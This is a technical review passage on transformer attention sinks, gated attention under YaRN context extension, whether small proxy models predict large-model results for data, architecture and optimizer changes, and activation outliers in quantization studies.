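In their 2025 study of gated attention, Qiu and colleagues took two models with 1.7 billion parameters through the whole process. They first trained both on 3.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. One model had a gate on the output of attention and no attention sinks, and slightly narrower feed-forward blocks kept its parameter count equal to the baseline's. The perplexities were 6.180 for the baseline and 6.130 for the gated model, a difference of 0.008 nats. Qiu and colleagues then raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1 million and trained both models on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of 32k (k stands for thousand). Finally,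 they used YaRN to extend the window to 128k. These are the RULER scores before and after that last step:

| Input length | Baseline, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Baseline, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8k | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16k | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32k | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64k | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
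| 128k | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the models are 0.27 points apart at 32k and less than 2 points apart at every shorter length, so a researcher who tested only at this stage, with a tolerance of 2 points, would have declared a match. After the extension, the gated model leads by 29 points at 64k and by 27 at 128k.

The baseline's score at 32k fell from 79.50 to 37.94 although the input length had not changed, and going from 32k to 64k lowered it by only another 0.43 points. Most of the collapse therefore came from YaRN's change to the position encoding, not from longer inputs. In this respect the experiment resembles post-training quantization.

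There is only one model of each kind, and Qiu and colleagues don't report how much RULER scores after YaRN vary between training runs with the same recipe. The 27-point gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but a second pair of models could have a much smaller one.

### Why the baseline might depend on its sinks

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the baseline uses sinks to adjust how attention spreads over the text. YaRN changes the attention scores, and the sink pattern may not adapt without retraining. The gated model controls the flow of information mainly through its gates, which depend on the current token's representation and are less affected by changes in position encoding. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect generalization to longer sequences.

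The hypothesis predicts that the baseline's attention to the first token changes when YaRN is switched on, but the paper reports no attention measurements after the extension. The gate also adds a non-linear step to attention and reduces massive activations, and these effects could explain the result instead.

Another of their variants could help to separate these explanations. In models with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 per cent of attention in the baseline, 4.8 per cent with the ordinary gate, and 45.1 per cent with a modified gate that could only scale outputs by factors between 0.5 and 1. If a model with the modified gate also kept its RULER scores after YaRN, the absence of sinks would not explain why the ordinary gate preserves them. Wang's sink logit would provide the opposite test, because it removes the first-token sink without gating the output.

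The amount of long-text training may also matter. Qiao and colleagues trained a model with 1.22 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 32k, and its RULER scores were still improving at the end of training. The benefits of longer training persisted after they extended the context window to 128k. The baseline of Qiu and colleagues might therefore have withstood YaRN better if it had been trained on more than 80 billion tokens at 32k.

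The gated model scores higher at every length, which is encouraging for engineers who want to know whether they can do without sinks, at least for this one pair of models. Neither stage of training included YaRN, so the result is not evidence about why sinks arose.

### Twelve matching figures

*Gated Sparse Attention* (Shen and Shen, 2026) seems at first to confirm the result. It combines gates with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones. For models without sparse attention, it lists RULER scores of 37.5 for the ordinary model and 66.6 for the gated one at 64k, and 31.7 and 58.8 at 128k.

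All twelve scores for these two models, from 4k to 128k, match those of Qiu and colleagues when rounded to one decimal place. But Shen and Shen describe a different experiment. Their models have 24 layers instead of 28 and gates in two places instead of one, and were trained on 400 billion tokens of a different data set instead of 3.5 trillion. Shen and Shen do not mention continued training at 32k, and a score of 79.5 at that length would be surprising without it. Their ordinary model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and C-Eval also match those of Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter baseline after rounding, although the baseline is almost nine times as large.

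Separate training runs don't agree this closely even with the same recipe, so the figures cannot count as an independent replication. This also means that Shen and Shen's own design, which scores 62.2 at 128k, has no reliable baseline.

### Training on late positions only

Sun and colleagues removed most sinks in a different way, by changing which predictions count during training. Normally every position in a sequence contributes to the loss, but in some of their 7-billion-parameter models, only positions from 1,024 or 2,048 onwards did. Earlier tokens still served as context, but the network received no direct penalty for predicting them badly.

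| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

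Shortening the sequences hardly affects the share of heads with a sink, but leaving out the early positions cuts it from 46 per cent to between 1 and 13 per cent. Perplexity stays close to the baseline's in three of the four models. The fourth, at 10.6, counts only half as many positions per sequence as the baseline. Its loss is 0.048 nats higher than the baseline's. Doubling the baseline's training text lowered its loss by 0.061 nats, so the smaller number of counted predictions could explain most of the gap.

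In the three models that keep a similar perplexity, the largest activation grows eight- to elevenfold while the sinks decline. This is the evidence for Sun and colleagues' claim that sinks can disappear while massive activations remain. The growth also makes the method unattractive for anyone who wants to remove sinks to make a model easier to quantize.

Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly support short-range prediction. A head that puts its spare attention on the first token can ignore distant text that wouldn't help, and they argue that a model trained only on long contexts no longer needs this ability. Their argument seems incomplete, because Vakilian and colleagues found that even several thousand tokens into a document, most of the tokens they tested could be predicted from nearby text alone. A way to ignore the rest should therefore still be useful.

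Another problem is that Sun and colleagues measured the sinks on 64-token inputs, and in the four models with a late start, none of those positions had counted towards the loss. Training still shaped the early tokens' representations, because later tokens draw on them, but the measurement doesn't show how attention behaves at the positions where these models learned to predict. Sinks could be common at position 3,000 even if they are rare at position 50.

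The perplexities are also hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues don't specify which positions enter the average. Later positions are usually easier to predict because they have more context. If the late-start models were scored only on late positions and the baseline on all of them, equal perplexity would hide a disadvantage. If every model was scored on all positions, the match would be more impressive, since the late-start models would have learned to predict early tokens without direct training.

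Whether a model with a changed loss range performs the same task depends on which task the claim is about. The baseline minimizes the average loss over positions 1 to 4,096, and the variant over positions 1,024 to 4,096. If "task" means the training objective, these are two tasks. A low sink ratio in the variant then shows that predicting text with plenty of context doesn't require sinks of the kind Sun and colleagues measured. It doesn't show this for the baseline's objective, which includes the openings of documents. If sinks fade when early predictions are left out of the loss, that is some evidence that the ordinary objective favours them.

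Researchers could answer the question without retraining the existing models by comparing the baseline's and variant's losses at each position and measuring sinks at both early and late positions. If a late-start model had few sinks anywhere and matched the baseline's loss at every position, it would be a counterexample for the original task too, without needing an added gate. If its loss were higher than the baseline's in the first thousand positions, it would have lost part of the task along with the sinks.

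## Whether small-model comparisons predict large-model performance

Wang's largest sink-logit model had 350 million parameters. Sun and colleagues trained variants with 7 billion parameters, but on only about 100 billion tokens, while developers now train models of that size on trillions. A claim about what text prediction requires of the largest language models is therefore an extrapolation, even if the match at the smaller size is certain.

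### Two assumptions about size

König and colleagues distinguish two assumptions that could justify using a proxy model. The simpler one is that the effect of a change is the same at every size:

τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ)

where ψ′ is a scaled-down version of the target recipe ψ. The weaker assumption lets the effect vary, as long as a curve fitted to several proxies captures how. Developers already rely on this for the learning rate, whose best value usually falls as models grow.

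Experiments on proxies alone cannot verify either assumption. The effect could change beyond the largest proxy run, so checking requires training at a larger scale. König and colleagues add that some behaviour cannot be studied with proxies at all. If an ability appears only above a certain size, researchers cannot use a smaller model to test whether a change of recipe harms it.

König and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. But that forecast concerned a single recipe, and a retraining experiment has to predict the difference between two. An error of 1 per cent is impressively small when forecasting one model, but on a loss of 2 nats it is 0.02 nats, which is larger than most of the gaps in dispute. The error cancels if it is the same for baseline and variant, but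 forecasts tend to fail when the recipe changes, and every retraining experiment changes the recipe.

### Choosing between data sets

The largest test of proxies, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), compared training data. It trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 3 seeds of each. For every pair of recipes, it checked whether the one that scored higher at a small size also scored higher at 1 billion parameters, on the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing recipes at 150 million parameters gave the right choice in about 80 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing, and used roughly 2 per cent of the compute. None of eight methods for extrapolating from several sizes gave better decisions for the same compute.

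Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Results on ARC Easy were predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while on BoolQ only partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter target models themselves predicted much better than chance. Some of the errors also come from variation in the target models, whose accuracy had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 percentage points for some recipes.

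An 80 per cent success rate is weak evidence about near-ties, which retraining experiments usually produce. Suppose the error in a proxy comparison is normally distributed with mean zero. If two recipes differ at the target size by one standard deviation of that error, the comparison ranks them correctly 84 per cent of the time. This falls to 54 per cent if they differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the difference between the recipes is within a tolerance.

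Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and used the same rate for every data recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this apparently fair procedure can mislead, because developers choose the data and then tune the large model to it. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on the web corpus DCLM and on a version with duplicates removed more strictly. The original corpus gave the lower loss at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

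They explain the reversal by looking at one training step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. A step at learning rate η changes the validation loss by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how far the training data push the weights in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second measures how much overshooting along curved directions raises the loss. Suppose data set A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature term of 4, and data set B has 0.9 and 2. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0098 with A and 0.0089 with B. At η = 0.2, it falls by 0.12 with A and 0.14 with B. The ranking reverses because A's larger curvature term outweighs its better alignment at the larger η.

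Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate, where the first term determines the ranking. They compared 23 data recipes on the small GPT-2 and on 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe. Lowering the proxy's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the rank correlation between the two sizes above 0.95. They also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that as width grows, training at a sufficiently low rate ranks data sets by the best loss each can reach.

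This remedy works better for comparing data than for comparing architectures. A retraining experiment on outliers partly tests whether a network trains stably at the learning rates developers use, and a tiny rate would hide any instability. Qiu and colleagues' plain DynamicTanh model failed to converge at rates of 0.001 or above, a weakness that probably would not have appeared in a proxy trained at 0.00001. When the architecture changes, it is safer to follow the principle behind the remedy and tune the baseline and variant separately at the small size.

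### Abilities that small models lack

Developers can respond to the threshold problem by choosing a proxy model just above the threshold. Trillion Labs' *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company chose a proxy for a 7-billion-parameter Korean and English model. On a set of Korean benchmarks, scores from models with 0.5 billion parameters were too noisy. Models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens, had clearly passed the point where scores start to rise. The company found the best settings at that size, then multiplied the learning rate by 0.57 for the full model, following a published rule that the best rate is proportional to compute to the power −0.125. The company chose the proxy size for practical reasons, based on where benchmark scores become informative, and this doesn't show that the settings chosen at 1.8 billion parameters were also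 the best at 7 billion.

A small model can appear to lack an ability because of how researchers measure it. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained small and large models on ten different selections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. Losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. On HellaSwag, small proxy models with chance-level accuracy still predicted which training text would help the large model, because their losses on the answers had already begun to differ. Similarly, Magnusson and colleagues found that several benchmarks became more than 80 per cent predictable with 0.01 per cent of the target compute when they scored proxies by the probability of the correct answer.

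Proxy models with 40 million parameters, trained with 1/370 of the large models' compute, still tracked the large models' performance on four of the test sets. They tracked it less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask for factual answers. A smooth measure of performance helps only if the small model has begun to learn the ability being tested.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, describes a two-step task that even large models had barely begun to learn. Three statements give people's birth years, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to supply the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33 per cent accuracy. After training on a trillion tokens of web text, no model of up to 8 billion parameters reliably did better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter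 transformers came closest, at about 50 per cent with no other text in the prompt, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of background. Comparing architectures on this ability would therefore need still larger models or different training data.

Allen-Zhu's solution is to change the data. Training on artificial text that exercises one skill at a time revealed differences between architectures in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, so the threshold doesn't depend on size alone. But a small model trained on artificial text differs from a large model in both data and size, so researchers have to check whether its results hold for natural text and for larger models.

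### Architectures

Retraining experiments mostly change the architecture or the optimizer, and fewer systematic tests cover those changes. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one can change with size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. But the compute ratio between an older and a newer transformer design seemed to stay constant. Removing a sink is more like changing the transformer design than switching to an LSTM, so small-model comparisons may be somewhat more reliable for it.

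The most relevant test covers several changes that appear in the outlier studies. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes to a standard transformer with 1.2 billion parameters (they count the baseline as a twentieth) and repeated some at 3 billion, measuring average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. They attempted twelve changed models at the larger size, and nine finished training. Of those nine, seven had beaten the baseline at the smaller size and two had scored below it, and all nine did the same at the larger size.

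The seven models ranked differently at the two sizes. The rank correlation was −0.27, but with only seven models the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.85 to +0.61, so the small experiment may have had some value for predicting the order or none. The gains were also not much larger than the noise. After correction for the number of tests, only two changes were significantly better than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters.

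One of those two was HybridNorm, which normalizes before attention and after the feed-forward block. At 1.2 billion parameters it gained 0.7 points. At 3 billion, training broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. No experiment at the smaller size had suggested this would happen. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model at both sizes, so tuning it separately might have prevented the failure.

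The other was Softpick, which is relevant here because its inventors reported that it eliminates attention sinks and reduces massive activations in models of up to 340 million parameters. In the form Zhao and colleagues describe, it subtracts 1/n from each of the n softmax weights and sets negative results to zero. A head that scores all tokens equally then outputs zero, so this is a compensated removal. Softpick gained 0.9 points at 1.2 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds, and it trained stably and kept its advantage at 3 billion. This is good evidence that its benefit isn't limited to very small models, although the two sizes differ by less than a factor of three.

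Loss would have been a poor guide to some of the failures. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid raised validation loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered accuracy by 16 points. A researcher who extrapolated only the loss could have predicted its value at 3 billion parameters exactly and still missed the drop in accuracy.

Too little training can hide a difference between architectures, just as small size can. Allen-Zhu first compared carefully tuned architectures with 1.3 billion parameters after 100 billion training tokens, and most scored about the same. He then trained 64 models on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. One change was adding Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. The models with Canon layers also apply rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's channels. The last column converts his WikiText perplexities into differences in loss.

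| Parameters | Tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks, ordinary | With Canon layers | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | −0.037 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | −0.034 |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | −0.032 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | −0.044 |

Each figure comes from the better of two learning rates. In every row, even the worst run with Canon layers beat the best ordinary run on the benchmarks. The gain in loss is roughly constant across a sixfold range of sizes, as the simpler of the two assumptions requires. At 100 billion tokens, however, the gain in benchmark scores had been mostly indistinguishable from variation between random seeds.

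Both groups that disagree about outliers trained their main models on only 100 to 120 billion tokens. Models with matching benchmark scores at that point could still diverge later, like those Allen-Zhu observed. This concern applies less to the groups' losses, which are far less noisy than benchmark scores.

Two designs that tie exactly at a small size can also differ clearly at a larger one. *Kunlun* (2026) compares two networks that recommend content to users, Kunlun and InterFormer. At 6 billion operations per prediction, each improved on an older baseline by 0.31 per cent. At 180 billion, Kunlun's gain was 0.79 per cent and InterFormer's was 0.50 per cent. The input features also changed between scales, so size may not fully explain the difference.

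The effect of a change can depend on structures elsewhere in the network. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting from smaller random weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 nats at 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Extrapolating from these results would suggest that the benefit vanishes in large models. The paper attributes the decline to layer normalization, which masks the smaller scale of the weights, and to attention sinks, which small initial weights make stronger. Removing both obstacles restored the gain. A trend measured in networks with sinks may therefore not hold in networks without them.

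### Optimizers

Researchers have measured several times how the advantage of other optimizers over AdamW changes with model size, and they disagree about the trend. They usually express the advantage as a speed-up. If AdamW would need 1.3 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, the speed-up is 1.3.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters and tested a few at 1.2 billion. The best optimizers had a speed-up of up to 1.4 times on the smallest models and about 1.1 times on the largest. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves for AdamW and Muon from 16 runs, and predicted from them that Muon would have a slightly higher final loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that prediction is right, anyone choosing between the two based on an experiment at any size they tested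 would pick the wrong one for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such decline with a similar set-up in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. The speed-up of Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They got this result by adjusting the learning rate and weight decay for each model size, using a rule specific to each optimizer. The rule keeps each step's effect on a layer's output about the same as the layer gets wider. Under this rule, the hidden-layer learning rate falls in proportion to 1/width for AdamW but stays constant for Muon when all dimensions grow together. Weight decay falls in proportion to 1/width for both optimizers.

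When Qiu, Chen and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate by AdamW's rule instead, its speed-up fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters. An advantage can therefore seem to shrink with size because researchers tuned the large models less well than the small ones. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this explains the decline Wen and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues fitted a curve for how the best settings change with size, but they checked it with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best loss.

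The evidence from larger models is inconclusive. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW, based on five model sizes from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. That is a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.18 times, close to Wen and colleagues' figure for their largest models, which were less than a third the size of the largest tested here. Kimi K2, a much larger model, was trained with a version of Muon. This shows that Muon works at that size, but not whether it is better than AdamW, because there is no matching AdamW run.

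These comparisons are sensitive to small errors in loss. Qiu, Chen and colleagues take from earlier work an estimate that loss falls with compute C roughly as C^(−0.05). At that rate, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent difference in compute (0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4), so slightly worse tuning at the larger size can erase a real speed-up.

The same risk applies to retraining experiments. A researcher who tunes a variant without outliers at 100 million parameters, then enlarges it using the baseline's scaling rules, may see it fall behind and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that large models need outliers. A ranking that holds for loss also may not hold for other measures. In Li and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, Muon's pretraining loss was 0.03 to 0.20 nats lower than AdamW's, but the two optimizers' ranking on learning new tasks without forgetting reversed as the amount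 of training text grew.

### Two curves that cross

A match at one size fixes only one point on each model's curve. Suppose that loss falls with the number of parameters N, and that the training text grows in proportion to N. With N in billions, let the fitted curves be

baseline: L(N) = 1.8 + 0.7 · N^(−0.36)
variant: L(N) = 1.8 + 0.7 · N^(−0.34)

These numbers are invented, but the baseline's are close to what Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives at 20 tokens per parameter. Both models have a loss of 2.5 nats at 1 billion parameters.

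| Parameters | Baseline loss | Variant loss | Difference | Baseline size with the variant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 3.404 | 3.331 | −0.072 | 0.11 billion |
| 1 billion | 2.500 | 2.500 | 0 | 1 billion |
| 10 billion | 2.106 | 2.120 | +0.014 | 8.8 billion |
| 100 billion | 1.933 | 1.946 | +0.013 | 77 billion |

Comparing the models only at 0.1 billion parameters would favour the variant, and comparing them only at 1 billion would show no difference, but at 100 billion the variant is worse by 0.013 nats. This gap is slightly smaller than the one at 10 billion because both curves are approaching the same floor of 1.8 nats. It is nevertheless equivalent to a larger proportional loss of parameters, since the variant performs like a baseline with 23 per cent fewer. A fixed tolerance in nats therefore permits a larger proportional loss as models grow.

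In practice, the exponents have to be estimated. Suppose each estimate comes from models of five sizes between 0.1 and 1 billion parameters and has a standard error of 0.01. That corresponds to seed noise of about 0.013 nats at the largest size, as large as the difference between two seeds in the mixture-of-experts routing study. The difference between the exponents is then 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.008 to 0.048. If the baseline's exponent stays at 0.36, the forecast gap at 100 billion parameters runs from −0.005 to +0.033 nats, so the variant could be anywhere from slightly better than the baseline to clearly worse.

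The floor is uncertain too, and this can matter more. Consider another curve for the variant:

L(N) = 1.7 + 0.8 · N^(−0.309)

Between 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, the variant's second curve stays within about 0.007 nats of its first, so ordinary seed noise would hide the difference. At 100 billion parameters, the second curve gives a loss of 1.893, which is 0.041 nats lower than the baseline's. The two curves fit the small models almost equally well but predict opposite rankings of the variant and the baseline at that size, which illustrates König and colleagues' objection.

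Real fits show that the choice of formula matters at this level. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, propose a public protocol in which researchers compare architectures at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, and fit a curve to each. They tested two forms of the curve on two baseline architectures:

additive: L = L∞ + a · M^(−p) + b · D^(−q)
coupled: L = L∞ + (a · M^(−p) + b · D^(−q))^r

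Here M is the compute per token, which stands for model size, and D is the number of tokens. The additive form has the same shape as Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Its average errors in predicting the best measured losses were 0.48 and 0.62 per cent, compared with 0.13 and 0.11 per cent for the coupled form. At a loss of 2.5 nats, those errors are about 0.012 to 0.016 nats for the additive form and about 0.003 nats for the coupled form. The additive form's errors were largest at the smallest and largest budgets, which is a problem for extrapolation. Even the largest budget here is far below those in the outlier studies, since training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 40 times as much compute.

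The same calculation can be applied to a real sink experiment, in which Wang's sink logit improved the loss by 0.005 to 0.010 nats at 50, 124 and 350 million parameters, with the largest standard error at the largest size. If the improvement follows a straight line in the logarithm of model size, the forecast at 7 billion parameters is an improvement of 0.003 nats, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 nats worse to 0.026 nats better. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that the standard errors are accurate and that the trend is a straight line. These experiments are good evidence about small models, but they can't establish whether a 7-billion-parameter model would match its baseline to within 0.01 nats.

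More small runs would narrow the interval, but one pair of larger runs can be more informative. In the invented example, the two curves for the variant differ by at most 0.007 nats between 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, but by 0.027 nats at 10 billion. Training the baseline and the variant once each at 10 billion parameters, with both properly tuned, would test the two forecasts at a size where they differ more.

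## Structures that appear or disappear with scale

A small model can stand in for a large one only if it contains the structure being studied. If outliers formed only in large networks, small ones would have none to remove, and a matched pair of small models would provide no evidence about them. This seemed plausible in 2022, because outliers appeared to spread through whole networks at a particular size.

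### Outliers at 6.7 billion parameters

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) examined ten fully trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if its value reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 per cent or more of the token positions. They chose these thresholds so that exactly one channel qualified in their smallest model.

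Outlier features affected 65 per cent of layers and 35 per cent of positions at 6 billion parameters, and every layer and 75 per cent of positions at 6.7 billion. A text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels. These channels have large values for most tokens, so they are what Qiu and colleagues later named residual sinks.

The table gives perplexities for five models from Meta. The first 8-bit version rounds each matrix with a single step size, and the second keeps the outlier channels at 16 bits.

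| Parameters | Full precision | 8 bits | Increase in loss (nats) | 8 bits, outlier channels at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 1.23 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 0.04 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 0.05 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 0.09 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 0.43 | 12.45 |

After simple rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts worse than the one with 1.3 billion. Keeping about 0.1 per cent of the channels at higher precision repairs nearly all the damage, which is strong evidence that the outliers cause it. But the damage does not simply grow with size. The smallest model loses the most, and in this family the steep rise comes between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. (For OPT, another family of models from Meta, Dettmers and colleagues found that accuracy after ordinary rounding collapsed at 6.7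 billion.)

Another weakness of the jump between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters is that the two models came from different developers, with different data, software and training settings. The model with 6 billion parameters must be GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, because Meta's five models had the sizes in the table and the four GPT-2 models in the study are much smaller.

A fixed threshold can also make gradual growth look sudden. If a channel's value rises from 5 to 7 in every layer and crosses the threshold, the share of affected layers goes from zero to 100 per cent, although the value has grown by only 40 per cent.

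Dettmers and colleagues found that the number of outlier features rose steadily as perplexity fell, with no exceptions, but that its relation to model size was uneven. They concluded that size is only one of several factors that affect outliers, along with the amount and quality of training data, and that trends in smaller models might reveal outliers before they spread.

Setting the outlier channels to zero in trained models raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while removing the same number of random channels raised it by 0.1 per cent. This ablation shows that these networks had come to depend on their outliers, but not that a large network has to develop them.

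### Retraining at 6 billion parameters

To find out whether large networks have to develop outliers, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the training recipe. They changed four things:

- weight decay;
- dropout, which switches off random units during training;
- gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update;
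- the 16-bit number format used in training, either fp16 or bf16, which covers a wider range of values at lower precision.

They began with 410 million parameters, where rounding to 8 bits did so little damage that there was hardly anything to compare. So they moved to 6 billion parameters and trained each variant for up to 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens if every sequence was full. These are average scores on eight tasks:

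| Variant with 6 billion parameters | Before rounding | At 8 bits | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, no clipping | 65.99 | 65.90 | −0.09% |
| Weight decay 0.001, no clipping | 66.21 | 65.38 | −1.36% |
| Weight decay 0.001, clipping | 65.37 | 65.65 | +0.41% |
| Weight decay 0.01, bf16 | 65.42 | 65.90 | +0.77% |
| Weight decay 0.01, fp16 | 64.91 | 63.87 | −1.73% |
| Dropout 0.4 | 64.17 | 63.98 | −0.27% |
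| Dropout 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 | −0.57% |

(The paper prints 62.99 for the first score, but the eight task scores average 65.99.)

Models trained with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.001 scored within 0.22 points of each other before rounding. The 0.001 model was slightly ahead, but it fell behind after rounding. Ahmadian and colleagues describe all the variants except dropout 0.8 as similar before rounding, but that takes a generous tolerance, because the model with dropout of 0.4 scored 1.76 points below the same recipe without dropout.

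Many of the changes are too small to interpret. The Copa100 task appears to have only 100 questions, so one changed answer moves the average by about 0.18 per cent, twice the 0.09 per cent change in the first row. The declines of 1.36 and 1.73 per cent are more convincing, although the paper reports only one training run for each setting. About half of each decline comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the two fragile models lost 3.0 and 4.3 points.

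None of the 6-billion-parameter models, including the fragile ones, had any outlier features as Dettmers and colleagues define them. Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, the lowest value at which only one channel in their fully trained 410-million-parameter model counted as an outlier. At that threshold, the fp16 model with weight decay 0.01 was the only 6-billion-parameter model with any outliers. When they defined an outlier relative to the spread of each token's values, the fully trained 410-million-parameter model had 55 and the 6-billion-parameter one had 7. Whether outliers become more or less common with size can therefore depend on the definition.

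The experiment shows that a network of this size need not develop outliers of the kind found in 2022. It compares models that differ in how much rounding degrades them. None of them had such outliers, so the experiment does not provide a matched pair in which the baseline has the outliers and the variant lacks them.

### The missing pair at 52 billion

Ahmadian and colleagues next trained models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, using only the recipe that had quantized best: weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout and bf16. At 52 billion, the average score was 77.31 before rounding and 77.39 after it. (Elsewhere the paper mentions a decline of 0.24 or 0.26 per cent, which is also negligible.)

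For contrast, Ahmadian and colleagues point to OPT-66B, whose scores on three tasks fell by about 42 per cent. OPT was a separate project with different data and a different architecture, so it can't serve as the baseline of a retraining experiment. In one example block, the rounding error of the OPT model with about 6 billion parameters was 27.7 times that of their model of similar size. Switching their model from bf16 to fp16 increased its error only 6.9-fold. Number format may therefore explain some of OPT's fragility, but probably not all.

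The pair is probably missing because it would have taken too much computing time. A 52-billion-parameter model took roughly 20 days on 2,048 processor cores, and a 6-billion-parameter variant took 72 hours on 128. One deliberately fragile large model would have used about as much computing time as 107 smaller variants.

The result at 52 billion parameters shows that a model of that size can tolerate rounding, so size does not inevitably make models fragile. But without a model of the same size trained by the unfavourable recipe, we can't tell how much the favourable recipe contributed to this tolerance, or how much it reduced performance before rounding.

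### Outliers in small models

The 410-million-parameter pilot could suggest that small models are simply the wrong place to study outliers. He and colleagues found otherwise. They measured outliers with kurtosis, which does not depend on the overall scale of the activations. If s(j) is the root-mean-square activation of channel j over many tokens, and there are d channels, then

kurtosis = mean of s(j)⁴ / (mean of s(j)²)²

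This is 1 if all channels are equally large and d if only one channel is nonzero. If k channels are equally large and the rest are zero, it is d/k.

Standard models with only about 130 million parameters already developed strong outliers, and rounding one with 125 million to 8 bits worsened its performance by 1.23 nats. The contrast with Ahmadian and colleagues' pilot may be partly due to the rounding method, since they gave each token its own step size. In the 2022 data, doing this reduced the 125-million-parameter model's degradation to 0.33 nats.

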